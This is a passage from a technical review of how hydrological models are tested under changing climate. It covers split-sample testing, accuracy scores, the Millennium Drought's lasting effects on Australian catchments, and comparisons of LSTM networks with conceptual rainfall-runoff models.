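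In a differential test, the hydrologist usually picks two or three contrasting periods in advance. With so few results, it is hard to separate the effect of climate from anything else that differed between the periods. Coron and colleagues avoided this choice in their study of 216 Australian catchments. Their generalized split-sample test covers all possible combinations of periods first and looks for the influence of climate afterwards:

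1. Slide a ten-year window along the record, one year at a time.
2. Calibrate the model separately on each window.
3. Run each calibrated version on every window that shares no year with its own.
4. Compare its error there with the error of the same model calibrated on the test window itself.
5. Plot the extra error, and the bias in total runoff, against the difference in climate between the two windows.

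A 32-year record contains 23 such windows, from years 1–10 to years 23–32. The first can pair with the 13 windows that start in year 11 or later, the second with 12, and so on:

13 + 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 91

Each pair gives two tests, one in each direction, so the total is 182. A record of *N* years with windows of *L* years gives (*N* − 2*L* + 1) × (*N* − 2*L* + 2) tests. Coron and colleagues report at most 156 tests per catchment, which matches the formula for 31 usable years. Gaps in the data reduced the average to 125.

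These totals overstate the amount of evidence. Thirty-two years contain only three decades that don't overlap, which allow only six tests. Coron and colleagues accepted the overlap to cover the full range of climatic differences, and they kept the calibration and test years separate within every test.

They applied the procedure to GR4J, SIMHYD and the six-parameter conceptual model MORDOR6. When the two windows had similar rainfall, the typical error was already 18 to 20% larger than if the model had been calibrated on the test window. When the calibration window had 15% more rainfall than the test window, the extra error rose to about 30% for GR4J and SIMHYD and 40% for MORDOR6. Moving from a drier calibration window to a wetter test window increased the error less. Differences in temperature and potential evapotranspiration (PET) had no comparable effect on this measure.

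Models calibrated on a wetter decade than the one they were tested on overestimated total runoff, and those calibrated on a drier decade underestimated it. When rainfall differed between the two decades by 10 to 20% and potential evapotranspiration by 1 to 2%, the error in mean runoff averaged about 20%.

Coron and colleagues suspect the models got the water budget wrong. Calibration can compensate for faulty rainfall data or for groundwater that crosses the catchment boundary, but the compensation may suit only the climate of the calibration period. In some catchments, the response to rain may itself have changed.

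The averages also hide large differences between catchments. GR4J's simulations of the Rose River for 1978 to 1987 were much the same whichever decade the model was calibrated on. Its simulations of Pranjip Creek varied widely, and the wetter the calibration decade, the more runoff it predicted. The climate had varied similarly in both catchments. Coron and colleagues could not find a characteristic that explained such differences, although the worst failures occurred where little of the rainfall becomes runoff. A user therefore has to test the model on the catchment where it will be used, because a good average over 216 others doesn't guarantee a good result there.

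### The 15% rule

Two years earlier, in *Climate non-stationarity* (2010), Vaze, Post and colleagues had proposed a limit on how far hydrologists should transfer a calibrated model. They ran four conceptual models on 61 catchments in south-east Australia. According to the conference slides *Regionalising hydrologic response under a changing climate* (2011), each catchment had at least 60 years of flow data, from which the researchers chose eight wet and dry periods. They calibrated each model on one period and used it to simulate the other seven.

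Vaze and colleagues concluded that a model calibrated on more than 20 years of data is generally usable if future mean rainfall is no more than 15% below or 20% above the mean of the calibration period. Hydrologists often simplify this to 15% in either direction. According to the slides, the dominant processes in the catchment, such as the timing of snowmelt, must not change much either.

The rule is a useful warning, but 15% is not a sharp threshold. In the tests by Coron and colleagues, errors increased gradually with the difference in rainfall, and biases of about 20% appeared within the range that the rule allows. Whether a bias of that size is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. The limit also comes from a region where rainfall controls runoff, so a hydrologist working in a snowy catchment should repeat the experiment there instead of using the same limit.

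### Which difference in climate to test

In south-east Australia, rainfall is the obvious variable to contrast, because evapotranspiration there depends more on water supply than on available energy. In colder regions, temperature may matter more. Coron and colleagues cite a study of 273 Austrian catchments by Merz and colleagues (2011), in which the best values for the HBV model's snow and soil parameters varied with temperature and potential evapotranspiration. For flood prediction, a tester can contrast small peaks with large ones, as Seibert (2003) did.

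Climate variables also tend to change together. Warm decades in the Australian records were usually dry as well, so test periods chosen by temperature alone would also have differed in rainfall. One way to avoid this is to select years by both variables. According to Nicolle and colleagues, Gaborit and colleagues (2015) fitted models to humid, cold years and tested them on dry, warm ones, then fitted models to dry, cold years and tested them on humid, warm ones.

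Testers must also choose between consecutive years and scattered ones. In *The transferability of hydrological models under nonstationary climatic conditions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012) chose two wet and two dry periods in each of 30 Australian catchments. Each period lasted at least five years, with annual rainfall staying above the mean in wet periods and below it in dry ones. The wet periods had 10 to 47% more rainfall than the long-term average, and the dry ones 10 to 28% less. Picking the driest individual years would give a stronger contrast, but scattered dry years don't reproduce a long drought, in which groundwater can keep falling from one year to the next.

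Repeated calibration is impractical for a model that takes an expert weeks to set up. For such cases, Nicolle and colleagues propose the robustness assessment test, which needs only one simulation of at least 20 years. The hydrologist calculates the bias in runoff for each year and checks whether it correlates with that year's temperature, rainfall or ratio of rainfall to potential evapotranspiration. If the model overestimates runoff mainly in dry years, it is unlikely to be reliable in a drier climate. On 21 French catchments, the test showed much the same trends as the generalized split-sample test.

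The shortcut uses the calibration years themselves, on the assumption that no single year has much influence on a long calibration. Nicolle and colleagues checked this assumption and found it reasonable for long records. The assumption is riskier for a large neural network, which can fit the individual years in its training data much more closely than a four-parameter model can.

### Which score to use

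NSE is a poor measure for comparing a model's performance in wet and dry periods. It equals one minus the model's mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow, and that variance is usually smaller in dry periods. Suppose the variance is 4 in a wet decade and 1 in a dry one. The same mean squared error of 0.4 then gives an NSE of 0.90 in the wet decade and 0.60 in the dry one. Even if the error halved to 0.2 in the dry decade, the NSE would be only 0.80.

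Sun and colleagues divided each catchment's record into dry, normal and wet years and found that every model had a lower NSE in the dry years. A transformer, another kind of neural network, had the largest gap, scoring 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet ones. Some of that gap may be due to the lower variance of the flow in dry years rather than worse predictions.

Coron and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each transferred model with the same model calibrated on the test period:

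extra error = (error after transfer / error with calibration on the test period) − 1

A value of 0.2 means that the transfer made the error 20% larger. The value measures only the error added by the transfer, so a model that is equally bad in every climate would get a perfect 0. The tester therefore also needs an ordinary accuracy score.

Sun and colleagues compare each model with HBV, run on the same period:

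skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error / HBV's mean squared error)

The ratio of the learned model's error to HBV's error stays roughly stable if a period is hard for both models. HBV was chosen for the comparison because anyone can rerun it when new data arrive. The weakness of this score is that it depends on HBV's performance, so if HBV gets much worse in a drought, a learned model's score can improve even as its own errors grow.

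Many hydrologists now use the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines three kinds of error:

KGE = 1 − √((β − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (ρ − 1)²)

Here β is the simulated mean flow divided by the observed mean, α is the same ratio for the standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the two series. In the earlier four-day example, Model B has a β of 1.2 and is otherwise perfect, so its KGE is 0.80. Model A has a β of 0.95 but an α of only 0.58, which lowers its KGE to 0.58. Model B therefore has the higher KGE, even though Model A's β is closer to 1.

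Both NSE and the usual KGE compare averages over the whole period, so a model can underestimate the wet years, overestimate the dry ones and still have a perfect β. In *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the long-term mean with one that changes over time, such as a separate mean for each year or month. They compare simulated and observed averages for each period, then calculate the variability and correlation terms using departures from those averages.

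Suppose a river's mean flow is 2 mm per day in a wet year and 1 mm in a dry year, and a model predicts 1.5 mm in both. Over the two years β is exactly 1, so the usual KGE contains no penalty for volume. With yearly averages the ratios are 0.75 and 1.5, and the new volume term is

((1 − 0.75)² + (1 − 1.5)²) / 2 = 0.16

The dry year contributes four times as much to this penalty as the wet one. This weighting is useful for drought planning, but a very small observed flow could dominate the score.

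Jawad and colleagues trained conceptual models and small LSTMs on 15 US catchments. Training with the new score improved the simulations in both wet and dry years, especially while rivers were receding after rain. But they deliberately balanced wet and dry years between the training and evaluation data, and put the wettest and driest years in the training set. Their results therefore support using the score to fit a model to a varied record, but don't show how the model would perform in an unfamiliar climate. Jawad and colleagues also count seasonal cycles and the alternation of wet and dry years as nonstationarity, a usage Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would reject.

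### Which data to use for the final model

A split-sample test leaves the hydrologist with a model calibrated on only part of the record. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, measured how much worse this makes the model. They set aside eight years at random and calibrated two conceptual models on between 1 and 16 of the remaining years, then repeated the experiment with 30 different sets of test years in each of three North American catchments. Using all 16 years worked best, except that some combinations of 15 years did slightly better, and nobody could have identified those in advance.

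Arsenault and colleagues also found that ordinary validation can lead a hydrologist to reject good parameters because the validation years happened to be difficult. But they used only catchments without a trend in flow, and choosing years at random made the test climate resemble the calibration climate, so their experiment couldn't show what to do when conditions are changing.

Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split‐Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, came to a similar conclusion on a larger scale. According to the magazine Eos, they compared 50 ways of splitting the data in 463 US catchments, using two models. Calibrating on older data and validating on newer data gave worse predictions for the final test period in every analysis. The most robust choice was to calibrate on the full record and skip validation. A follow-up, *Can hydrologists improve model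 performance by calibrating their models to discontinuous data?*, found the same with test periods that always came after the calibration data. A model calibrated only on the older years probably predicts less well because it lacks the most recent information about the catchment.

This is a good reason to use all the data in the final model, but not a reason to skip testing. As a compromise, Arsenault and colleagues suggest validating the model first and, if the result is acceptable, recalibrating it on all the data. The test score then applies to the equations and the calibration method. No unused observations remain for checking the final parameter values, so the hydrologist has to assume the extra data did no harm.

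Developers of learned models also need held-out data during training, for example to decide when to stop. They can make those decisions first and retrain on the full record later. The order of the years matters for the test itself. *RiverFormer* (2026), which introduces a neural network for forecasting streamflow, tests its model only on observations made after all the data used to train and select it. In ordinary cross-validation, a developer may test a model on data from 2005 after training it on data from 2015, by which time a dam or a new suburb may already have altered the river. The training data would then contain information about the change that no forecaster had in 2005.

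Sun and colleagues repeat such a test with a moving window. They train the LSTM on all the data before a five-year window, test it on the window, then move the window forward by a year and retrain. Over five rounds, from 2016–2020 to 2020–2024, the model's median NSE varied by less than 0.02. This is good evidence that the model is stable under recent conditions, but the rounds are far from independent because neighbouring windows share four of their five years.

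A hydrologist with good reason to expect a drier future also has a case for calibrating mainly on dry years. Li and colleagues recommend choosing a part of the record that resembles the target climate, and Vaze and colleagues recommended recent, drought-affected records for south-east Australia. This is compatible with Klemeš's advice to calibrate a model on wet years and test it on dry ones when preparing for a dry future, because his procedure tests whether the model can extrapolate. Calibrating the final model on dry years reduces how far it has to extrapolate.

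Using only the relevant part of the data throws away information. A hydrologist can instead keep all the data and give the relevant part more weight. Sun and colleagues tried this across catchments by sampling arid and snowy ones three times as often during training. This raised the LSTM's median NSE in arid catchments from 0.38 to 0.47 without lowering its overall score. Giving more weight to days with low flow seems just as sensible but did not help, so a tester should check any such adjustment before relying on it.

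### The limits of the record

The historical record limits how large a change in climate a model can be tested on. In most of Coron and colleagues' catchments, a decade's rainfall stayed within about 10% of the long-term mean. The hardest possible drying test there would fit a model to a decade with 110% of mean rainfall and test it on one with 90%, an 18% fall. Potential evapotranspiration (PET) stayed within about 3% of its mean. The weak effect of temperature and PET in their results therefore gives little reassurance about several degrees of warming.

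Shorter windows would increase the contrast but leave less data for calibration. A longer record helps, though persistence limits how many independent wet and dry spells it contains. If a record contains only one severe drought, it provides only one test of how a model performs in such conditions.

Hydrologists can test a model against a larger difference in climate by applying it to catchments in a warmer region. But those catchments also differ in soils, vegetation and geology, and in France a change of place lowered scores far more than a change of climate did. If the model failed, hydrologists would not know which difference was responsible. They can also run a model on invented weather that goes well beyond the record, but then they have no observed runoff to check the results against.

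## When the catchment itself changes: Australia's Millennium Drought

South-east Australia's Millennium Drought was long enough to test models well outside their usual range. It began around 1997 and lasted until about 2009, or until the floods of 2010 by some definitions. It covered more than 500,000 square kilometres and in many places was the longest drought in 100 to 150 years of records. *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the drought cost up to 1.6% of Australia's gross domestic product.

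Flow in many rivers fell further than the lack of rain could explain. The conceptual models in *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought* overestimated flow and also got worse on most other measures. Hydrologists have since tried to work out how much of the error came from processes missing from the models and how much from badly chosen parameters.

### Less runoff from the same rain

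Suppose a catchment used to produce 100 mm of runoff in a year with 700 mm of rain, and 0.4 mm less for every millimetre of rain below 700 mm. In a year with 600 mm of rain, it should produce 60 mm. If the gauge records only 40 mm, the lower rainfall explains 40 mm of the 60 mm drop, and something else explains the other 20 mm. A model that perfectly described the old relation would overestimate that year's runoff by 50%.

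Saft and colleagues (2015) looked for such gaps in records from across south-east Australia. According to a 2022 review by Fowler and colleagues, they compared the relation between annual rainfall and annual runoff during the drought with the relation before it. They used annual totals to smooth out single storms and seasonal changes in storage, and counted a catchment as shifted if the two relations differed significantly at the 5% level. About half of the catchments had shifted, producing less runoff than before from the same annual rainfall. Most of the shifted catchments were relatively dry and flat, with little forest, and many of their streams also stopped flowing on more days of the year.

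At the 5% significance level, false alarms alone are unlikely to explain shifts in half of the catchments. Persistence in the rainfall can imitate a trend in a flow record, but it does not explain the shifts well either, because the test accounts for each year's rainfall. The test may even have missed some changes in catchments where runoff varies a lot from year to year.

The obvious next question was whether the rivers would recover when the rain returned. Peterson, Saft and colleagues (2021), in *Watersheds may not recover from drought*, followed 161 catchments in the state of Victoria until 2017. Their method, available as CRAN's *hydroState* package for the statistical language R, treats a catchment as switching between hidden states. In simplified form:

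runoff in a year = *a* + *b* × rainfall in that year + random error

The value of *a* depends on the state, so a catchment in a low-runoff state produces less water from the same rain. The software fits versions with one, two or three states and selects the version that best balances accuracy against the number of parameters. If a single state is enough, the relation has not changed. The analyst does not have to decide in advance when the drought began or ended.

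Eight years into the drought, 51% of the catchments had switched to a low or very low runoff state. Those that switched back after the rain returned in 2010 were mainly in the east. Seven years later, the number of recovered catchments was no longer growing, and 37% of all catchments were still in a low state. About 80% of these, or roughly three in ten of all the catchments, showed no sign of recovering soon. The average loss of runoff was 92 mm a year, according to Physics Today's *Droughts may permanently change watersheds and ecosystems* (2021). Changes in land cover, the seasonal pattern of rain or the way the gauges measured flow did not explain the loss.

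Little seems to have changed since. The Victorian Government's *At a glance* (2025) reports that about one-third of assessed catchments are still in the low-runoff state, despite recent wet years. Researchers have reported similar shifts in California, Chile, China, Europe and central Asia. The hydrologist Peter Troch said in Science News' *Rivers might not be as resilient to drought as once thought* that no hydrological model had allowed for such a lack of recovery.

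### Why the catchments may have changed

In late 2020, hydrologists, plant scientists and other specialists met online to look for a physical explanation. Their review lists 24 possible causes. They asked whether each one was stronger in this drought than in earlier ones, whether it occurred where catchments had shifted, whether it could remove enough water, and whether it could explain the lack of recovery. They judged 3 plausible and 10 inconsistent with the evidence, and put the other 11 in between.

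The three plausible causes are the length of the drought, the slow drainage of groundwater from hillsides, and the thicker layer of unsaturated ground that this drainage leaves behind. They fit together as follows:

1. Before the drought, rain seeping into the hillsides roughly balanced the groundwater draining out of them. The water table was close to the surface, so springs fed the streams and storms ran quickly off patches of wet ground.
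2. The drought reduced the seepage, known as recharge, but groundwater kept draining through cracks in the rock to the valley floors, where plants and evaporation removed much of it.
3. The water table sank year after year. Springs weakened, the wet patches shrank, and more of each storm soaked in.
4. Water now had to cross a thicker unsaturated layer to reach the groundwater. It arrived later and more gradually, which gave plants more time to take it.
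5. Further downstream, some stretches of river that used to gain water from the ground began to lose water to it.

An invented example shows why the length of the drought matters. Suppose recharge and drainage are both 50 mm a year, and then recharge drops to 30 mm while drainage stays the same. The groundwater is 20 mm lower after one year and 260 mm lower after thirteen. If recharge then returns to 50 mm, the groundwater stops falling but stays 260 mm lower. Even with recharge of 60 mm a year, refilling would take 26 years. In a real hillside, drainage would probably slow as the water table fell, which would limit the decline and help recovery.

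Several observations support this account. Water levels in boreholes fell across Victoria throughout the drought. The catchments that shifted commonly have fractured rock and broad, sediment-filled valley floors, while most of the mountain catchments that didn't shift have steep, V-shaped valleys. According to the review, it is less certain that groundwater also drained away beneath catchment boundaries, because about a third of the shifted catchments are not near a regional groundwater system that could carry it.

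But the evidence consists of broad patterns, and the review did not calculate how much runoff each process removed. Few boreholes are in the uplands, where much of the decline would have happened. The comparison with earlier droughts goes back only to 1950, when fewer than 20% of the gauges were operating. Two earlier droughts, in 1895–1903 and 1939–1945, were more similar in length, but hardly anyone measured how the rivers responded. The argument that the drought's length was the main cause therefore depends heavily on one event.

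Vegetation is the main alternative explanation. Peterson and colleagues found that evapotranspiration took a larger share of the rain in catchments that had not recovered. They suggest that plants adapted to the drought in a self-sustaining way, so that a catchment can have more than one stable state and stay in the drier one after the rain returns. The review places this idea in the middle category because the evidence comes from water budgets, and nobody has identified the change in the plants. Extra carbon dioxide is another possible cause, but it could either increase or reduce plants' water use, because plants lose less water per leaf but may also grow more leaves. Most of the Australian research on this effect concerns forests, whereas the shifts occurred mainly in grassland.

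The groundwater and vegetation explanations are compatible. If groundwater drains to a valley floor and plants take it up there, evapotranspiration rises as a share of rainfall, which is what Peterson and colleagues found. A water budget for the whole catchment can't show whether the plants changed first or the groundwater did. Seven years of data after the drought are also too few to distinguish a permanent new state from a recovery that takes decades.

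The review concludes that dry autumns contributed to the low flows but do not explain the shift. In many areas, rainfall declined most in autumn, when the soil normally becomes wet enough for winter rain to run off. Dry soil in early winter absorbs rain that would otherwise reach the river, so the same annual total produces less runoff. But autumns had been just as dry in other drought years since 1950, and runoff now fell short of expectations based partly on those years.

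Sunnier springs fit the location of the shifts better, because they increased potential evapotranspiration (PET) in central and western Victoria, where almost all the catchments shifted. But the increase did not continue after the drought, so it cannot explain why the rivers stayed low.

### A store that refills every year

Most conceptual models cannot represent a decline that lasts thirteen years because their stores forget too quickly. The leaking bucket described earlier loses 5% of its water to the river each day and, when PET is 4 mm, another 2% to the air. Suppose two such buckets receive the same weather, but one starts with 100 mm less water. The difference shrinks by 7% a day:

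100 mm × 0.93³⁰ ≈ 11 mm after 30 days

100 mm × 0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07 mm after 100 days

By the next year, the drier bucket behaves exactly like the other one, so each year of a thirteen-year drought affects it only as much as an isolated dry year would.

Models in practical use have slower stores, but they show the same weakness. In *Many Commonly Used Rainfall‐Runoff Models Lack Long, Slow Dynamics*, Fowler, Knoben and colleagues (2020) found that five common models could not reproduce the multi-year declines observed during the drought. Their simulated stores mostly rose and fell with the seasons.

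Simply slowing a store down may not solve the problem. In many models the slow store empties into the river, so it would keep supplying water through a long drought. During the Millennium Drought, the groundwater sank while contributing less and less to the streams. In 2025, Zhang, Fowler and Peel, in *Can conceptual rainfall-runoff models capture multi-annual storage dynamics?*, proposed that a model needs three components:

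- a store for long-term changes
- a separation between that store and the direct production of streamflow
- a way for the store to lose water gradually, for instance through evapotranspiration or groundwater leaving the catchment

They tested 46 models in three Australian catchments where storage had declined for years. They also ran the models through an artificial drought to see whether streamflow would recover with a delay. Five of the nine models with all three components passed both tests, compared with one of the other 37.

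This is strong support for the proposal, though three catchments are a small sample. Four models that had the components still failed, some because their equations were too restrictive and others because the calibration settings prevented the slow store from working. Kollet (2026), an editor of the journal that published the full study, notes that calibration did not generally fix the models and could lead to massive overfitting. Kollet also concludes that a simple model is not necessarily a good one. The result with the nine models supports a narrower conclusion, that a modeller should add the specific missing process.

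In *Variable storage capacity in hydrological models to enhance performance under contrasting climates*, Trotter, Saft and colleagues tried a simpler fix on five models in 155 Victorian catchments. They made the size of each model's main store depend on recent climate, to imitate the changing connection between stored water and the surface. This is easy to add to an existing model, but a modeller would still have to know how the store should respond to a drought longer than any on record.

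### Failures that came from calibration

A model that fails in a drought may only need different parameter values. In *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* (2016), Fowler, Peel and colleagues checked how often this is true. They applied five conceptual models, each with 4 to 13 adjustable parameters, to 86 Australian catchments with few dams and little change in land use, for 430 combinations. In each catchment they separated the seven consecutive years with the lowest flow from the rest of the record.

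They first calibrated the five models on the non-dry years and tested them on the dry years, as in an ordinary differential split-sample test. All five had a median Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) of at least 0.8 in calibration. In the dry years, GR4J had a KGE below zero in more than a quarter of the catchments.

Then they searched for parameters that worked in both periods. The search algorithm tries many parameter sets and discards any set if another does at least as well in both periods and better in one. The remaining sets form what is called a Pareto front, which shows how much accuracy in one period a modeller must give up to gain accuracy in the other. For the model IHACRES on the Rocky River in South Australia, the cost was small:

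| Parameters chosen to fit | KGE in the driest seven years | KGE in the other years |
|---|---|---|
| The other years | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| The driest seven years | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Both periods | Above 0.80 | Above 0.80 |

The ordinary test would have rejected IHACRES here, although some of its parameter sets simulated both climates well. The search found no such set for GR4J in the same catchment. The next table gives results for all 430 combinations under two standards for an acceptable score.

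| KGE required in both periods | Failed the ordinary test | Search found parameters that passed | Search found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 282 | 155 | 127 |
| Above 0.8 | 347 | 120 | 227 |

Therefore, 55% of the apparent failures at the lower standard and 35% at the higher one were failures of calibration. The ordinary test can also hide a real improvement in a model. A modified version of GR4J lets the soil dry out below the level at which it produces runoff, which gives the model a longer memory. On the Rocky River, the original and modified versions looked equally good when calibrated on one period at a time, but the modified version came closer to fitting both periods together.

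These results weaken the case against conceptual models, but they don't show that anyone could have used them to predict streamflow during the drought. The search found the successful parameters using flow data from the dry years, which a water manager in 1996 did not have. Fowler and colleagues make this point and do not recommend the search as a way to calibrate models. They also had no independent period on which to test the parameters.

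Even with this advantage, in 12 of the 86 catchments none of the five models reached a KGE of 0.7 in both periods, and in 30 none reached 0.8. Most of these catchments were drier and flatter than the rest and had lost a larger share of their flow. Saft and colleagues found shifts in the same kinds of catchment, which suggests that missing processes explain at least part of these failures.

### Telling a bad fit from a missing process

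A modeller with data from before and during a drought can narrow down the cause of a failure in several steps.

1. **Calibrate on the dry years alone.** If the model can't match them even then, the equations are unsuitable for that catchment or the data are poor. If it also fails when calibrated on the wetter years alone, the problem is not specific to drought.
2. **Search for parameters that fit both periods.** If some exist, the original calibration was at fault. If the model fits each period separately but never both together, its equations probably lack something that changed between them. GR4J often failed in this way.
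3. **Check the search itself.** An algorithm can miss good parameters. Fowler and colleagues ran theirs three times in each case and usually increased the number of trials until the results agreed. They also compared it with another algorithm in 100 cases and got nearly the same score in 76.
4. **Plot the error over time.** On the Harvey River in Western Australia, a parameter set with good scores in both periods still had ten-year average flows that drifted well away from the observed ones.
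5. **Compare the simulated storage with groundwater levels.** If the boreholes show a long decline and the model's stores refill every winter, the model is getting the runoff right for the wrong reason.

Data errors can complicate every step. For instance, if rain gauges miss some of the rain in one part of the record, a sound model may seem unable to fit both periods.

A modeller who knows that good parameters exist must still find them without data from the changed climate. The choice of score can help. Fowler and colleagues cite a German study by Hartmann and Bárdossy (2005), in which calibrating on annual as well as daily flows reduced the error in annual flows from 30% to 10%. But if the record before the change contains no sign of a slow process, no score can reveal how strong that process will be.

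Planners can now use the drought record to reject models that fail to simulate it. In the 86 catchments, the median drop in flow during the driest seven years was 55%. That is about as large as the biggest declines that one set of projections for south-east Australia gave for 0.9 °C of warming, so a model that simulates the drought well has at least been tested on a change of that size. Greater warming could reduce flow further. Stanley (2022), in *Surprise hydrological shifts imperil water resources*, reports a recommendation that planners allow for unexpectedly low flows during and after droughts until hydrologists have models that can predict these shifts.

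## Choosing between learned and process-based models

Many of the conceptual models that failed in the Australian drought could not represent groundwater levels that kept falling for thirteen years. A neural network has no prescribed water stores, so in principle it can learn a slow process that a modeller left out. Since 2018, hydrologists have compared networks with process-based models on hundreds of rivers, and the networks have usually predicted runoff more accurately. But in most of these comparisons, the test years resembled the training years. Someone who expects a different climate also needs to know how the networks work and where their accuracy comes from.

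### How an LSTM calculates runoff

An LSTM predicts one day's runoff by working through the preceding months of weather a day at a time. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018), in *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, used 365 days of weather for each prediction. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, used 270 days and added information about each catchment. Each day's input to the 2019 network combined five weather values (precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure) with 27 fixed catchment attributes, including elevation, soil and average rainfall.

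Let *x*ₜ be the inputs for day *t*, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network also carries two lists of 256 numbers from one day to the next. The cell state, *c*, is its memory. The hidden state, *h*, is the part of that memory that affects the next day's calculation. Both start at zero, and the network updates them every day:

| Quantity | Equation | What it does |
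|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | *f*ₜ = sigmoid(*W*₁*x*ₜ + *U*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₁) | Sets how much of each memory entry to keep |
| Input gate | *i*ₜ = sigmoid(*W*₂*x*ₜ + *U*₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂) | Sets how much new information to add to each entry |
| Cell input | *g*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃*x*ₜ + *U*₃*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₃) | Supplies the new information |
| Output gate | *o*ₜ = sigmoid(*W*₄*x*ₜ + *U*₄*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₄) | Sets how much of each entry to pass on |
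| Cell state | *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ | Adds the new information to what is left of the old memory |
| Hidden state | *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ) | Passes on the selected part of the memory |

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each *W* and *U* is a table of weights, and each *b* is a list of constants. After the last day, *n*, one more equation converts the hidden state into runoff, which the modeller then scales back to millimetres:

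runoff = *W*₅*h*ₙ + *b*₅

These equations give the network about 296,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, whereas GR4J has four adjustable numbers. The weights start at random values. The computer predicts runoff for a batch of days, measures the error, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. It then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with other days. Kratzert and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to 531 US catchments, using about 1.7 million daily flows. They scaled the errors by how much each river's flow varies, so that the wettest catchments would not dominate the training.

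### Where the comparison with stored water stops

The cell state resembles the storage in a conceptual model. On a day with a PET of 4 mm, the leaking bucket described earlier loses 7% of its water, so

*S* tomorrow = 0.93 × *S* + *P*

This has the same form as the equation for the cell state, with a forget gate of 0.93 and precipitation as the new information. But the LSTM's gates also change with the weather. If the forget gate for one memory entry stays at 1 during frost, and each of 60 snowy days adds 0.05, the entry grows to 3. If a thaw then lowers the gate to 0.9 and nothing more is added, the entry drops to about 1 in ten days. In a 2018 study, Kratzert and colleagues found an entry that behaved much like this in a snowy catchment. It rose once the temperature fell below freezing and emptied quickly in spring, although they had given the network no snow measurements.

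In a bucket model, water that leaves the bucket becomes runoff or evapotranspiration. When an LSTM's forget gate removes part of a memory entry, the equations don't require an equal amount to appear as either. The output gate can raise predicted runoff without reducing the stored memory, and the update added to an entry can be negative, so rain may lower it. A match between one entry and the snowpack is good evidence that the network tracks snow, but it doesn't show that the network accounts for all the water.

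The network's memory also starts from zero for each prediction and covers only 270 or 365 days of input, so a network set up this way cannot carry a decline in groundwater from one year to the next. Conceptual models also lose the decline if their stores refill every winter. A longer input might help the network, but only if the training data contain enough long droughts to learn from.

### The evidence from past records

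In the first large test, the two kinds of model performed about equally well. In 2018, Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of 241 US catchments on 15 years of data and compared the results with those of the Sacramento model, a well-established conceptual model. In the typical catchment, the Sacramento model's NSE was 0.03 higher. The LSTMs had a higher mean NSE, 0.63 against 0.58, because they failed badly in fewer catchments. Training a network on a whole region and then adjusting it to each catchment raised the LSTMs' median NSE to 0.72, against 0.71 for the Sacramento model.

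The advantage became clear in 2019, when Kratzert and colleagues compared the single LSTM network for 531 catchments with process-based models that other research groups had already calibrated. The table covers the 447 catchments that all the models had simulated. The LSTM's predictions are averaged over eight networks that started from different random weights, and HBV's are averaged over 100 calibrated versions.

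| Model | Fitted to | Median NSE | Catchments with NSE of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | All catchments together | 0.76 | 1 |
| HBV | Each catchment | 0.68 | 9 |
| mHM | Each catchment | 0.67 | 7 |
| mHM | All catchments together | 0.53 | 29 |
| Sacramento | Each catchment | 0.60 | 13 |
| VIC | Each catchment | 0.55 | 10 |
| VIC | All catchments together | 0.31 | 41 |

With one set of weights for the whole country, the LSTM outscored models that researchers had fitted to each river individually. But this was an ordinary split-sample test, in which the network trained on data from 1999 to 2008 and predicted flows in the same rivers in the decade before. The LSTM also did worse than HBV on two measures that matter to a water manager. Its typical bias was 0.03 standard deviations in mean flow, against 0.01 for HBV, and 55% in the lowest flows, against 18%. The low-flow measure is very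 sensitive to the single smallest flow in the record, so the gap may overstate how much worse the LSTM is at predicting low flows.

Researchers who introduce a model can favour it without meaning to, for example by giving it better data. *The Great Lakes Runoff Intercomparison Project Phase 4* (Mai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) left less room for this. The teams behind its 13 models all used the same data, and they received the weather for the validation years only after they had finished calibrating. They calibrated at 141 gauges and kept another 71 for validation. The LSTM simulated streamflow best in every test, including the hardest one, which combined new places with new years. Models calibrated separately at each gauge did well at those gauges but lost accuracy elsewhere, and models calibrated by region did poorly in cities, on heavily regulated rivers and in US farmland.

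However, the LSTM was set up to simulate only streamflow, so Mai and colleagues could not include it when they compared the models on evapotranspiration, soil moisture and snow.

Clark, Lerat and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of changed conditions in *Deep learning for monthly rainfall–runoff modelling*. They fitted a small LSTM and WAPABA, a conceptual model with five parameters, to monthly data from each of 496 Australian catchments. They trained the models on data up to 1995 and tested them on data from 1996 to as late as 2020, so in the south-east the models had to predict the Millennium Drought from a wetter period. The LSTM matched or beat WAPABA in 69% of the catchments. Its median NSE was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for WAPABA.

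The 69% figure favours the LSTM because Clark and colleagues counted two models as equal if their squared errors differed by up to 5% of the combined total. The LSTM's squared error could be about a tenth larger than WAPABA's and still count as a match. The LSTM's advantage is clearer in the worst failures. In 11 catchments, WAPABA's NSE dropped from above 0.5 in training to below −0.5 in the test. The LSTM did better in all 11 and scored above 0.5 in four of them. The LSTM's NSE dropped in the same way in only one catchment, and WAPABA did even worse there.

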